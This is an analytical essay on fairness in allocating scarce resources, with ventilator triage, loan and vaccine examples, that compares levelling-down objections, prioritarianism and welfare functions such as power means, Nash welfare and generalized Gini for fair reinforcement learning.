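The case for a lottery is strongest when the candidates are alike and the resource is indivisible. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* (Palacios-González, Pugh and colleagues, 2021) accepts random allocation between two hospitals that serve similar populations and are equally able to use another ventilator. Random allocation is also hard for politicians to manipulate. But hospitals are rarely so similar. Suppose two hospitals each have six intensive care patients, but one has two nurses per shift and the other has three. A seventh patient is likely to do better at the hospital with three, so a lottery would lower the expected number of survivors. However, favouring hospitals with low death rates may favour well-off communities.

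Another question is whether patients from groups that have suffered injustice should get extra weight. In *Affirmative action in healthcare resource allocation*, Zohny, Davies and Wilkinson (2022) find a compelling case for a weak policy, which removes bias and practical barriers so that similar patients have equal chances. They distinguish this from a strong policy, which gives preference to members of disadvantaged racial groups. Supporters of the strong policy argue that injustice has contributed to the illnesses that now reduce these patients' chances of getting a ventilator. Early in the pandemic, Black men in the UK were 4.2 times as likely to die of COVID-19 as White men, and the death rate for Black people was still almost double that for White people after accounting for other risk factors.

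The main argument against a strong policy for ventilators is that it could lead to more deaths, including in the groups it is meant to help. Patients in poor health are more likely to die on a ventilator and may need it for longer, which prevents others from using it. Race is also an imprecise guide to disadvantage, since some members of a disadvantaged group are better off than some members of an advantaged one. These conflicts are much weaker for vaccines, because the people at greatest risk usually have the most to gain.

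Zohny and colleagues suggest a limited role for race in ventilator decisions, as a tie-breaker or in borderline cases. Britain's National Health Service considered but did not adopt a triage score out of 28, under which patients who scored more than 8 would not receive invasive ventilation. A hospital could subtract one point for patients from a disadvantaged group. In a learning system, this would be like a fixed bonus for treating them. The ventilator study's penalty instead favours any group that is behind, including one with no history of disadvantage, and only while it is behind.

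### What parity between groups leaves open

Groups can have equal access while their members fare very differently. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients and receive 50 ventilators. In each group, half the patients have an 80% chance of survival with a ventilator and half have a 20% chance. If the system gives the first group's ventilators to the patients with the best chances, about 40 survive. If it chooses at random in the second group, about 25 survive. The ventilator study's parity ratio would still be 100%. This could happen without intent to discriminate, for example if the second group's medical records were too poor to predict who would benefit.

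*Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs* (2020) notes that the main theories of distributive justice take individuals as their unit, and concludes that evaluating only the distribution between groups is misguided. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) also says that these theories are typically about individuals. Measuring groups is still useful because many forms of discrimination show up only as a pattern across many people, and whether a single patient lives or dies reveals little about whether a policy is biased.

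Parity also does not specify who has an equal claim. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) treats this as a separate choice, made before choosing a pattern. The ventilator study compares all patients who needed a ventilator, so it treats their claims as equal whatever their prognosis. Comparing each group's share of ventilators with its share of the city's population would be a mistake if one group were sicker. A designer who thinks more urgent need creates a stronger claim would have to compare patients with similar needs across groups.

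### The levelling-down objection

Even a reward that includes both total benefit and equality can rise when somebody loses and nobody gains. Suppose the score for an allocation to two people is half the sum of their benefits minus half the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The allocation (1, 1) has a sum of 2 and no variance, so it scores 1. The allocation (1, 6) has a mean of 3.5, and each person is 2.5 away from it, so the variance is 6.25 and the score is 3.5 − 3.125 = 0.375. A system that maximizes this score would choose (1, 1), although (1, 6) makes one person much better off and nobody worse off.

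If the second person has x more than the first, who has 1, the score is

$$1 + \frac{x}{2} - \frac{x^2}{8}$$

The score rises until x = 2, returns to 1.0 at x = 4, and then keeps falling. Starting from (1, 6), a system could therefore raise the score from 0.375 to 1.5 by destroying three units of the second person's benefit.

Parfit called this kind of problem the *Levelling Down Objection*. It applies to people who believe that inequality is bad in itself, not only because of effects such as envy or domination. If they are right, a disaster that brings the better-off down to everyone else's level must be in one way a change for the better, even though it helps nobody. Parfit's starkest example is blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind. Nearly everyone accepts that this would be wrong overall, but the objection is the stronger claim that it would not be good in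 any way.

Levelling down is a practical risk when some resources cannot be transferred. In the example with 200 ventilators, suppose group B's hospital has enough staff to run only 60, so at most 30 of its patients survive. A system that saved as many lives as possible while keeping outcomes equal would give group A 40 ventilators and leave 100 unused, and 60 people would survive instead of 135. A hospital could also reduce the ventilator study's penalty by leaving ventilators idle when the next patient came from a group that was ahead, but the system's selection rule does not leave ventilators idle while patients wait.

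In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down is common in systems that classify people. Their main example is an imaginary cancer-screening system that misses more cases among Black patients. Engineers can lower its threshold for flagging Black patients, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. They can also close any remaining gap by missing more cancers among White patients. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran two popular fairness toolkits on standard datasets, both narrowed the gap between groups partly by reducing performance for the better-performing group. They propose a minimum acceptable rate for every group, which is a form of sufficiency.

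Their findings do not carry over directly to scarce resources. Missing a White patient's cancer does not help a Black patient, but refusing a ventilator to one patient usually makes it available to another. A fall in one group's access is therefore levelling down only if nobody else benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality with a baseline that each group must at least reach, equal to what that group would have without any fairness requirement. This rules out levelling down, but when supply is fixed it can also rule out redistribution. If the baseline in the first table were the division that saves the most lives, group A could keep all 200 ventilators.

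### Pluralism and priority

One reply is that a *pluralist egalitarian* values both equality and total benefit, and so can judge levelling down to be worse overall. Parfit compares a society in which everyone is at 150 with two unequal ones. Most pluralists would prefer the society with half the people at 199 and half at 200 to the equal one, because the gain is large and the inequality small. They would reject the one with half at 101 and half at 200, because the total is only slightly higher and the inequality is great.

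A reward that combines total benefit with a fairness penalty has this pluralist form, but whether it avoids levelling down depends on its details. Parfit separates *strong* egalitarians, who think inequality can make an outcome worse overall even if it harms nobody, from *moderate* ones, who think the benefits always outweigh the inequality in such cases. The variance score is strong, since it ranks (1, 6) below (1, 1). If the penalty is λ times the gap between two people, one more unit for the person who is ahead adds 1 to the sum and λ to the penalty, so the reward is moderate if λ is below 1 and strong if it is above 1.

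Parfit thought that moderates only partly escape the objection, because they still hold that levelling down is good in one respect. He argued that a moral theory must be plausible about such respects as well as in its overall verdicts (Parfit, 2012). The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, but he would not blind anyone, because equality is not all that matters. Temkin also questions the principle behind the objection, that nothing can be bad if it is bad for nobody. It might be bad if murderers fared better than saints, even if this harmed none of them. Parfit concluded that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

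This dispute matters less for a learning system than in philosophy, because a policy depends only on how the reward ranks outcomes overall. A moderate reward never ranks levelling down as an improvement, whatever its designer believes about the value of equality.

The other reply is prioritarianism, which Parfit called the *Priority View*. It holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, but does not treat equality as valuable in itself. Parfit compares this to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe, but not because others are lower down. Likewise, a benefit to a badly off person has extra weight because of that person's own level, and would have it even if nobody else were better off. If we score outcomes by summing the square roots of each person's level, (1, 1) scores 2 and (1, 6) scores about 3.4, so a gain for one person always counts in favour of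 an outcome. Many welfare functions share this property.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that prioritarianism can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over substantial ones to people who are better off still. Buchak, in *Relative Priority*, defends a position between the two views, in which a person's benefit counts for more because that person is worse off *than others*, although inequality is not itself bad. Siddique and colleagues weighted the lower and higher totals unequally, which fits this idea because the weights depend on people's ranks and not on their absolute levels.

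### Separating the decision-maker from the individual

All these aims require a measure of how well people are doing, and fairness measures often use the decision itself, such as whether a bank approved a loan. But a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it. Blandin and Kash (2023), in *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities*, therefore define two separate quantities, the decision-maker's cost C and the individual's benefit W. A threshold τ sets the smallest benefit that counts as a good outcome. Their version of demographic parity requires good outcomes to be equally likely in both groups:

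$$P(W \ge \tau \mid Z=0) = P(W \ge \tau \mid Z=1)$$

Here Z is the person's group. In reinforcement learning, W is an expected return calculated from the individual's benefits instead of the decision-maker's rewards. In the ventilator task, the condition would require equal outcomes if W were survival, and equal access if W were receiving a ventilator.

Blandin and Kash also redefine *equal opportunity*, which normally means that qualified people in each group are equally likely to get a good decision. But a decision can change who appears qualified. If a hospital counted survivors as qualified, and nobody survived without a ventilator, every qualified patient in every group would have received one, however biased the hospital was. Blandin and Kash instead count a person as qualified if some available decision would have been good for both that person and the decision-maker. This would include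 patients who died but would have survived with a ventilator.

The framework still leaves the moral choice to whoever sets W and τ. In a test on 1,000 German loan records, Blandin and Kash assigned a cost of 5 to lending to a bad risk and 1 to rejecting a good one, and assumed that applicants and lenders shared these costs. They set τ so that any applicant who did not default had a good outcome. By this measure, fairness and low cost went together, whereas the usual measures had suggested a trade-off. But a bank that rejected everyone would also be perfectly fair by this measure, since nobody would default.

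An earlier workshop paper, *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* (Blandin and Kash, 2022), turned the idea into a reward with three weighted terms: the lender's profit, the current applicant's credit score, and a penalty equal to the gap between two groups' scores. In the simulation, the disadvantaged group's scores were less likely to rise after a repaid loan. Blandin and Kash compared policies with and without the extra terms (each with a weight of 1), and also a policy that maximised profit but had to approve creditworthy applicants from both groups at nearly equal rates. The figures are averages over 5,000 runs of ten decisions each.

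| Policy | Profit | Disadvantaged group's score | Advantaged group's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.097 |
| Profit with equal approval rates | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Profit and credit scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 | 0.101 |
| Profit, credit scores and equality | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.067 |

Requiring equal approval rates left both groups worse off and nearly doubled the gap between them, because the same decision affected each group differently. Rewarding credit scores directly helped both groups, and adding the equality term helped them further while narrowing the gap. But profit was 70% lower than under the profit-only policy. The equality term also widened the difference between the groups' shares of creditworthy applicants from 5.1 to 8.9 percentage points, so whether it made the groups more equal depends on which measure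 of equality the designer uses.

The three-term reward does not rule out levelling down. A rise in the better-off group's score increases the credit term only when the current applicant comes from that group, but it increases the gap at every step. Both groups gained in this simulation, but they might not in another. Blandin and Kash suggest that rewarding each group's score as a separate objective may be better, which would remove the term that penalises gains by the better-off group.

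## Can one welfare function express both goals?

A reward with a separate fairness penalty can fall when one person gains and nobody loses. A well-chosen welfare function avoids this while still favouring those who have least, so one formula can express both goals.

A formula also keeps the designer's judgements consistent. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2025) shows how easily separate judgements can form a cycle. Someone might rank (6, 6) above (5, 9) because it is equal, and (6, 7) above (6, 6) because one person gains and nobody loses. The same person might then rank (5, 9) above (6, 7) because neither is equal and (5, 9) has the larger total. Every option is then ranked below another. A function that gives each allocation a single number cannot produce such a cycle.

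### Three conditions

Many papers on fair reinforcement learning require a welfare function to meet three conditions, which Siddique and colleagues (2020) took from the theory of fair division:

- *Efficiency*: the score rises if somebody gains and nobody loses.
- *Impartiality*: the score stays the same if people swap benefits.
- The *Pigou–Dalton principle*: the score rises if a better-off person gives part of their benefit to a worse-off person, the total stays the same, and the gap between the two shrinks.

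In symbols, if $u_i > u_j$ and $0 < \delta < u_i - u_j$, then replacing $u_i$ with $u_i - \delta$ and $u_j$ with $u_j + \delta$ must raise the score. Weng also required that the transfer not reverse which person has more, but this makes no difference when the score is impartial. For example, moving 6 units in (10, 2) gives (4, 8), which has the same score as (8, 4), the result of moving only 2 units.

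No condition follows from the other two. A score equal to minus the gap between two people meets impartiality and the Pigou–Dalton principle, but it fails efficiency because it ranks (0, 0) as highly as (5, 5). The plain sum meets efficiency and impartiality but generally fails the Pigou–Dalton principle, as *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the first person in (10, 2) gives 3 units to the second, the result is (7, 5) and the sum is still 12, so maximising the sum does not favour either allocation.

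The Pigou–Dalton principle leaves many pairs of allocations unranked, even when their totals are equal. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) calls one allocation more equitable than another if a finite series of such transfers and swaps leads from the second to the first. We can check this by comparing the smallest benefit in each, then the sum of the two smallest, and so on. The allocations (1, 7, 7) and (2, 4, 9) both total 15. The worst-off person has more in the second, but the two worst-off people together have 8 in the first and 6 in the second. Neither is more equitable by this definition, so a designer needs another reason to choose between them.

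The principle also cannot rank the allocations in the running example, X = (10, 2), Y = (7, 4) and Z = (5, 5), because their totals differ. Moving from X to Y takes 3 units from the first person and gives 2 to the second, so a third is lost. Moving from Y to Z takes 2 and gives 1, so half is lost. Welfare functions that meet all three conditions can still differ in how large a loss they allow.

### Two families of functions

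*Does the Gini index represent people's views on inequality?* (2024) describes two standard approaches. One transforms each person's benefit and averages the results. The other sorts people by how well off they are and weights them by rank.

*Power means* belong to the first approach. For n people with positive benefits,

$$M_p(u) = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

When p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) notes that power means satisfy the Pigou–Dalton principle whenever p is below 1.

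The geometric mean is also known as *Nash welfare*, after John Nash's solution to the problem of how two bargainers should divide a gain:

$$M_0(u) = (u_1 \times u_2 \times \dots \times u_n)^{1/n}$$

Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the benefits, ranks allocations in the same order as the product of the benefits or the sum of their logarithms. The logarithmic version is called proportional fairness.

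Network engineers often write the same family as *α-fairness*:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \neq 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln u_i$$

Setting p = 1 − α gives the same ranking, so α = 0 is utilitarian, α = 1 is Nash welfare, and a very large α approaches maximin. The scores differ, however. At α = 2, the allocation (5, 5) scores −0.4, whereas the matching power mean scores it 5. A power mean is the level that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as the actual allocation. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) adds the fairness score of a group of taxi drivers to the revenue of the company that coordinates them, and uses the power mean because both terms should be in comparable units.

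The *generalized Gini function* takes the second approach. The economist John Weymark introduced it in 1981:

$$G_w(u) = w_1 u_{(1)} + w_2 u_{(2)} + \dots + w_n u_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

Here $u_{(1)}$ is the lowest benefit, $u_{(2)}$ the second lowest, and so on, and the weights add up to 1. Equal weights would give the mean, and putting all the weight on the lowest benefit would give the minimum. If each weight is far larger than the next, the function approaches leximin. The weights must be positive and strictly decreasing because the mean and the minimum each break one condition. Transfers don't change the mean, and (2, 2) and (10, 2) have the same minimum.

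The table shows how both families score the running example.

| Welfare function | X (10, 2) | Y (7, 4) | Z (5, 5) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (p = 1) | 6.00 | 5.50 | 5.00 | X |
| Power mean, p = 0.5 | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5.00 | Y |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | 4.47 | 5.29 | 5.00 | Y |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 3.33 | 5.09 | 5.00 | Y |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 2.77 | 4.91 | 5.00 | Z |
| Minimum | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | Z |
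| Gini, weight 0.55 on the worse-off | 5.60 | 5.35 | 5.00 | X |
| Gini, weight 0.65 | 4.80 | 5.05 | 5.00 | Y |
| Gini, weight 0.75 | 4.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 | Z |

With a Gini weight of w on the worse-off person, X, Y and Z score 10 − 8w, 7 − 3w and 5. X is best when w is below 0.6, Y between 0.6 and two thirds, and Z above two thirds. Among power means, X and Y tie where $10^p + 2^p = 7^p + 4^p$, at p ≈ 0.62, and Y and Z tie where $7^p + 4^p = 2 \times 5^p$, at p ≈ −1.49. These ties correspond to α ≈ 0.38 and α ≈ 2.49.

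Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) warn in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that small changes in p can sometimes lead to very different policies. Even in this example, lowering p from 0.63 to 0.61 would reduce the first person's allocation from 10 units to 7.

### Distance or rank

Power means weight a small gain by how much the recipient already has, in proportion to $u^{\,p-1}$, whereas Gini functions weight it by the recipient's rank. In X, the first person has five times as much as the second, so a small gain for the second person counts 5 times as much as an equal gain for the first under Nash welfare, and 25 times as much at p = −1. Under a Gini function with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, it counts 3 times as much, and this ratio would be the same if the benefits were 10 and 9.9.

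A second difference is that, with Gini weights, a person whom the decision does not affect can change which option is best. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and a third person is present. If that person has 20 units under both Y and Z, Y scores 7.67 and Z scores 7.50. If they have 5 units under both, Y scores 4.83 and Z scores 5.00. The best choice changes because the third person's allocation alters the others' ranks. This cannot happen with a power mean, where the third person adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison.

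Kim and colleagues describe power means as the only family of welfare functions that satisfies several key axioms, including monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale. The generalized Gini function also meets these three, so the result depends on a further axiom, *separability*, under which the welfare of people unaffected by a choice should not influence it. Separability suits prioritarians, but not designers who agree with Buchak that being worse off than others strengthens a person's claim.

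### What the numbers have to mean

Using each function requires an assumption about how to compare benefits between people. The last column of this table lists changes to the measurements that would not affect the ranking of allocations.

| Function | What must be comparable | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Gains | Adding a different constant for each person |
| Minimum | Levels | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone |
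| Generalized Gini | Gains and levels | Adding one constant for everyone, or multiplying by one positive factor |
| Nash welfare | Each person's own proportional gains | Multiplying by a different positive factor for each person |
| Other power means with p below 1 | Gains and levels, measured from a meaningful zero | Multiplying by one positive factor for everyone |

Suppose the designer multiplies the second person's benefits by ten, which turns the options into (10, 20), (7, 40) and (5, 50). The sum now selects Z instead of X, and the minimum selects X instead of Z. The products are 200, 280 and 250, so Nash welfare still selects Y. Fan and colleagues see this as a practical advantage, since designers do not have to tune the relative scales of the rewards. It is a drawback when the designer knows the scales. If a treatment really brings one patient ten times as much benefit as another,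 that difference does not affect which option Nash welfare selects.

Nash welfare depends on where zero is set. If everyone has 10 more units, the options become (20, 12), (17, 14) and (15, 15), with products of 240, 238 and 225, and the best choice changes from Y, the second option, to X, the first. Under a generalized Gini function, every score rises by 10 and the ranking stays the same. The designer must therefore decide whether zero means death, life without the treatment, or something else before using Nash welfare.

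Zero and negative benefits cause more serious problems. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the product is zero if anybody has nothing. Nash welfare therefore ranks (100, 0) equal to (1, 0), which violates efficiency. Even in a large population, one person at zero makes every allocation to the others equally good. Negative powers have the same problem. With negative benefits, the product can reverse the ranking. For example, (−4, −6) has a product of 24 and (−2, −3) has a product of 6, although both people are worse off in the first.

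Such returns are common in reinforcement learning. In the ventilator study, each death gives a reward of −1. In the taxi model of Tu and colleagues, a driver who travels to another zone without a passenger receives a negative reward equal to the cost of the trip. Tu and colleagues therefore assume that every feasible policy keeps the drivers' expected returns within the range where the chosen function works, and suggest a different function or an added constraint if this assumption fails. Kim and colleagues require every reward to be strictly positive.

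A common workaround is to add a small constant to each benefit before taking logarithms, but the constant can decide the outcome. Suppose the options are (100, 0) and (1, 1). With a constant of 0.001, the products of the adjusted benefits are about 0.1 and 1.0, so the equal allocation scores higher. With a constant of 0.1, they are about 10.0 and 1.2, so the unequal allocation scores higher.

The generalized Gini function accepts any real numbers. So does a third family, named after the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, which *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) studies alongside the other two:

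$$K_\kappa(u) = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa u_i} \right), \qquad \kappa > 0$$

The welfare function approaches the mean benefit as κ shrinks towards 0 and the minimum benefit as κ grows. In the running example, X is best when κ is below about 0.07, Y is best from there up to about 0.48, and Z is best above that. Adding the same constant to everyone's benefits does not change the ranking, but changing the unit of measurement can, unless the designer also adjusts κ.

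### Which penalties are also welfare functions

For two people, a penalty on the gap is the same thing as a Gini function. If a is the lower benefit and b the higher one, then

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{b-a}{4} = \frac{3}{4}a + \frac{1}{4}b$$

The mean minus a quarter of the gap therefore equals a generalized Gini function with weights of 3/4 on the worse-off person and 1/4 on the better-off person. More generally, subtracting λ times the gap from the sum gives the same ranking as a generalized Gini function with a weight of (1 + λ)/2 on the worse-off person. The switches found earlier for the penalised sum, at λ = 0.2 and λ = 1/3, correspond to Gini weights of 0.6 and 2/3.

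There is also a link to the *Gini coefficient*, which *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) calls by far the most popular measure of inequality. It takes the average difference between all pairs of people, counting each person's zero difference from themselves, and divides it by twice the mean, written $\bar{u}$:

$$\text{Gini} = \frac{1}{2n^2 \bar{u}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} |u_i - u_j|$$

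For two people, the Gini coefficient is the gap divided by four times the mean. Multiplying the mean by one minus the Gini coefficient gives the mean minus a quarter of the gap, which is the function above. In X, the Gini coefficient is 8/24, or one third, and 6 × 2/3 = 4. The weighted sum is also 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 10 = 4.

With n people, the mean times (1 − Gini) is a generalized Gini function whose weights fall in equal steps from the worst-off person to the best-off, such as 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three people. A designer can strengthen the penalty by using the mean times (1 − λ × Gini) with λ above 1, but Wei proves that this score never falls when somebody gains if and only if λ is at most n/(n − 1). At that limit, the best-off person has a weight of zero and the worst-off person a weight of 2/n. This is maximin for two people, but with 100 people the worst-off person's weight is 0.02, only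 twice an equal share. In a large population, a penalty based on the ordinary Gini coefficient therefore cannot come close to maximin without violating efficiency. A designer who wants stronger priority for the worst-off has to choose steeper weights directly.

Other penalties work less well. Tu and colleagues give incomplete conditions for subtracting a penalty from the mean to yield a suitable function. They require the penalty to be convex, treat everyone alike and be zero under perfect equality, but they don't limit its weight, c. The next table shows how large c can be before a gain for one person can lower the score. The last column follows *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (2016), which classifies several of these measures by how they respond to transfers.

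| Penalty subtracted from the mean | Efficient if | Every gap-reducing transfer raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| c × mean × Gini coefficient | c is below n/(n − 1) | Yes |
| c × standard deviation | c is below 1/√(n − 1) | Yes |
| c × mean absolute deviation | c is below n/(2(n − 1)) | No |
| c × range (highest minus lowest) | c is below 1/n | No |
| c × variance | Nobody is more than 1/(2c) above the mean | Yes |

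Transfers between people in the middle don't change the range, and a transfer between two people who both stay above the mean doesn't change the mean absolute deviation. The standard deviation reflects every transfer, but with 100 people its weight has to stay below about 0.1 to ensure that the score never rises when someone loses benefit, as it could in the earlier levelling-down example. For the variance, the designer can't choose a safe weight without knowing how unequal the benefits can become.

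Subtracting the Gini coefficient from the mean, without first multiplying it by the mean, also fails. The coefficient is a ratio, so it stays the same if everybody's benefit doubles, while the mean doubles. A penalty that dominates when benefits are small therefore becomes negligible when they are large.

This kind of welfare function cannot express the ventilator study's penalty either, because the penalty depends on groups' shares of ventilators and not on how much anyone benefits.

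Counting how many people reach a minimum level, one way to express sufficiency, also fails. With a minimum of 5, a transfer that turns (6, 2) into (4, 4) makes the two people equal but reduces the count from one to zero. Raising everybody from 5 to 10 increases the total but leaves the count unchanged.

### Why fixed weights on named people fail

Designers sometimes seek balance by giving each person a fixed weight and maximising the weighted sum. Fan and colleagues imagine a delivery company whose learning system neglects some locations. When the engineers increase the reward for deliveries there, the system starts to neglect other locations.

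A weighted sum of two people's utilities can fail to select an equal allocation, whatever the weights. Suppose the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the weights are a and 1 − a. The options then score 10a, 10(1 − a) and 4. At least one weight is 0.5 or more, so one of the unequal allocations always scores at least 5, and no choice of a selects (4, 4). Nash welfare selects it because the products of the utilities are 0, 0 and 16. A generalized Gini function also selects it if the weight on the worse-off person is above 0.6.

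The Gini function succeeds because it reassigns its weights for each allocation, always giving the largest weight to whoever has least. Its score is therefore the lowest weighted sum that any assignment of those weights could produce. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the allocation (10, 0) would score 8 if the larger weight went to the first person and 2 if it went to the second. The function uses the lower score, 2, which is less than the 4 that the equal allocation scores.

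Siddique and colleagues (2026) present a proof that at least one policy with the highest generalized Gini score is always optimal under some fixed weighting. The three allocations are a counterexample if the system must pick one of them outright, but the claim holds if the system may choose at random and the function applies to average benefits. A coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each person 5 units on average, which is better for both than (4, 4). Even then, a fixed weighting gives the system no reason to prefer the coin flip, because with equal weights the coin flip, (10, 0) and (0, 10) all score 5. The coin flip may still be unfair, since one person always ends up with nothing.

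### Giving some people more weight

Impartiality is appropriate only if everyone has an equal claim. An internet provider may owe better service to customers who pay more, and the people running a health programme may want to favour a disadvantaged group. Designers can allow for this without returning to fixed weights by treating a person with a stronger claim as if they were several people.

Under Nash welfare, this means repeating that person's benefit in the product. If the first person in the running example counts twice, X scores 10 × 10 × 2 = 200, Y scores 196 and Z scores 125, so X is best. If the second person counts twice, the scores are 40, 112 and 125, so Z is best. Either choice changes the result, but neither brings back the problem of fixed weights, because (4, 4) still beats (10, 0) and (0, 10), whose products are zero however often each person counts. *Online Social Welfare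 Function-based Resource Allocation* uses weighted power means, which generalise this to fractional weights.

*Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions* (Yu, Siddique and Weng, 2023) does the same for the Gini function. In its example, the Gini weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the three users have importance weights of 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. This is equivalent to a population of six in which the first user appears four times. Splitting each Gini weight equally over two of the six places gives 1/4, 1/4, 1/6, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12.

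If the users receive (10, 5, 15), the sorted list is 5, 10, 10, 10, 10, 15, and the score is 9.17. The first user's total weight is two thirds, compared with one third under the ordinary function. Raising this user's benefit from 10 to 12 increases the score to 10.50. Swapping the benefits of the other two users leaves it at 9.17, because they are equally important. Changing those benefits from 5 and 15 to 12 and 8, which have the same total but are closer together, raises it to 9.67. (Yu and colleagues misprint two intermediate values in this calculation, but these scores are correct.)

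The Pigou–Dalton principle now holds only between users of equal importance. If the first user gives one unit to the second, the allocation changes from (10, 5, 15) to (9, 6, 15). The gap between these two users shrinks, but the score falls from 9.17 to 8.75 because the first user's loss counts four times. Preferential treatment therefore permits some inequality that an impartial function would reduce, and the importance weights need separate justification.

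Importance weights can also restore impartiality when the entries are group averages. Suppose one district has 900 people and another has 100. A welfare function that weights the two averages equally gives each person in the small district nine times the influence of a person in the large one. With importance weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the function counts every resident equally, as if each received their district's average benefit.

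## Should fairness hold at each step, in each run or on average?

A welfare function scores one list of benefits, but a learning system produces many. Each step of a run has its own vector reward, each run has its own totals, and chance makes those totals differ from run to run. A designer who has chosen maximin or Nash welfare still has to decide which list to score.

### Three objectives from one function

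Let $r_t$ be the vector reward at step t of a run with T steps, W the welfare function, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over all the runs a policy might produce. The designer can apply W at three points:

- *Welfare of each step's reward*: $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, W(r_t)\right]$
- *Average welfare of returns*, or expected scalarised return (ESR): $\mathbb{E}\left[W\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right)\right]$
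- *Welfare of average returns*, or scalarised expected return (SER): $W\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\right]\right)$

If W is a plain or weighted sum, the order of adding and averaging makes no difference, so all three objectives are the same. They can differ when W is nonlinear, as maximin, Nash welfare and the generalized Gini function are.

Suppose a clinic receives one indivisible unit of a drug each day for two days, and two people want it. The next table gives the undiscounted maximin scores of four policies.

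| Policy | Possible totals | Welfare of each step's reward | Average welfare of returns | Welfare of average returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person gets both units | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin toss for both units | (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A fresh toss each day | (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Taking turns | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One of the two people gets nothing each day, so the step measure is 0 whatever the clinic does. If the clinic tosses a coin once, one person ends up with nothing in every run, although each gets one unit on average. If it tosses again each day, the two people end up equal in half of the runs. Of these three policies, only taking turns gives both people a unit in every run.

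In this example the scores never fall from left to right. The same is true of the minimum, the generalized Gini function and the power means with p up to 1, because adding up days and then averaging runs lets one person's good luck offset another's. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, note that averaging runs before applying W never lowers the score for any concave W, by Jensen's inequality. They also warn that a policy can maximize the welfare of average returns and still have an average welfare of 0.

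How much this matters depends on whether luck is independent from day to day. If the clinic tosses a coin each day for 10 days, the worse-off person gets about 3.8 units on average, out of a possible 5. Over 100 days, the average is about 46 out of 50. Independent tosses mostly even out over a long run, so the two measures nearly agree. But if a single toss decides who gets the units every day, one person gets nothing, however long the run lasts.

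### Fair steps and unfair runs

Scoring fairness at each step lets a standard algorithm use W(r_t) as an ordinary reward. It suits benefits that people need at every step and cannot make up later, such as drinking water. For other benefits, it can produce the inequality it was meant to prevent. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, Alice and Bob receive a cake and a doughnut at every step, one item each. Alice values the cake at 0.2 and the doughnut at 0.5, while Bob values them at 0.3 and 0.5. If Alice gets the doughnut, the lower benefit is 0.3, and if Bob gets it, the lower benefit is 0.2. Maximin applied to each step therefore gives Alice the doughnut every time, and after ten steps she has 5 and Bob has 3. Giving Alice the doughnut in only six of the ten steps would give them 3.8 each.

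Scoring only the final totals can also hide unequal waits. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country for all four months. Both plans deliver 40,000 doses to each country, but under the first, people in B wait two months for any protection.

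Alamdari and colleagues therefore define *periodic fairness*, which scores the totals so far at regular checkpoints. Suppose the score is the lower of the two countries' totals at the end of each month, in thousands, summed over the four months. The plan that serves A first scores 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60, and the steady plan scores 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. Alternating shipments of 20,000 would score 80, although the step measure would give them 0. Checkpoints can also follow events, such as every millionth dose. COVAX, the international programme for distributing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and its allocation algorithm took past deliveries as an input. The ventilator study similarly applies its penalty to the running totals every day.

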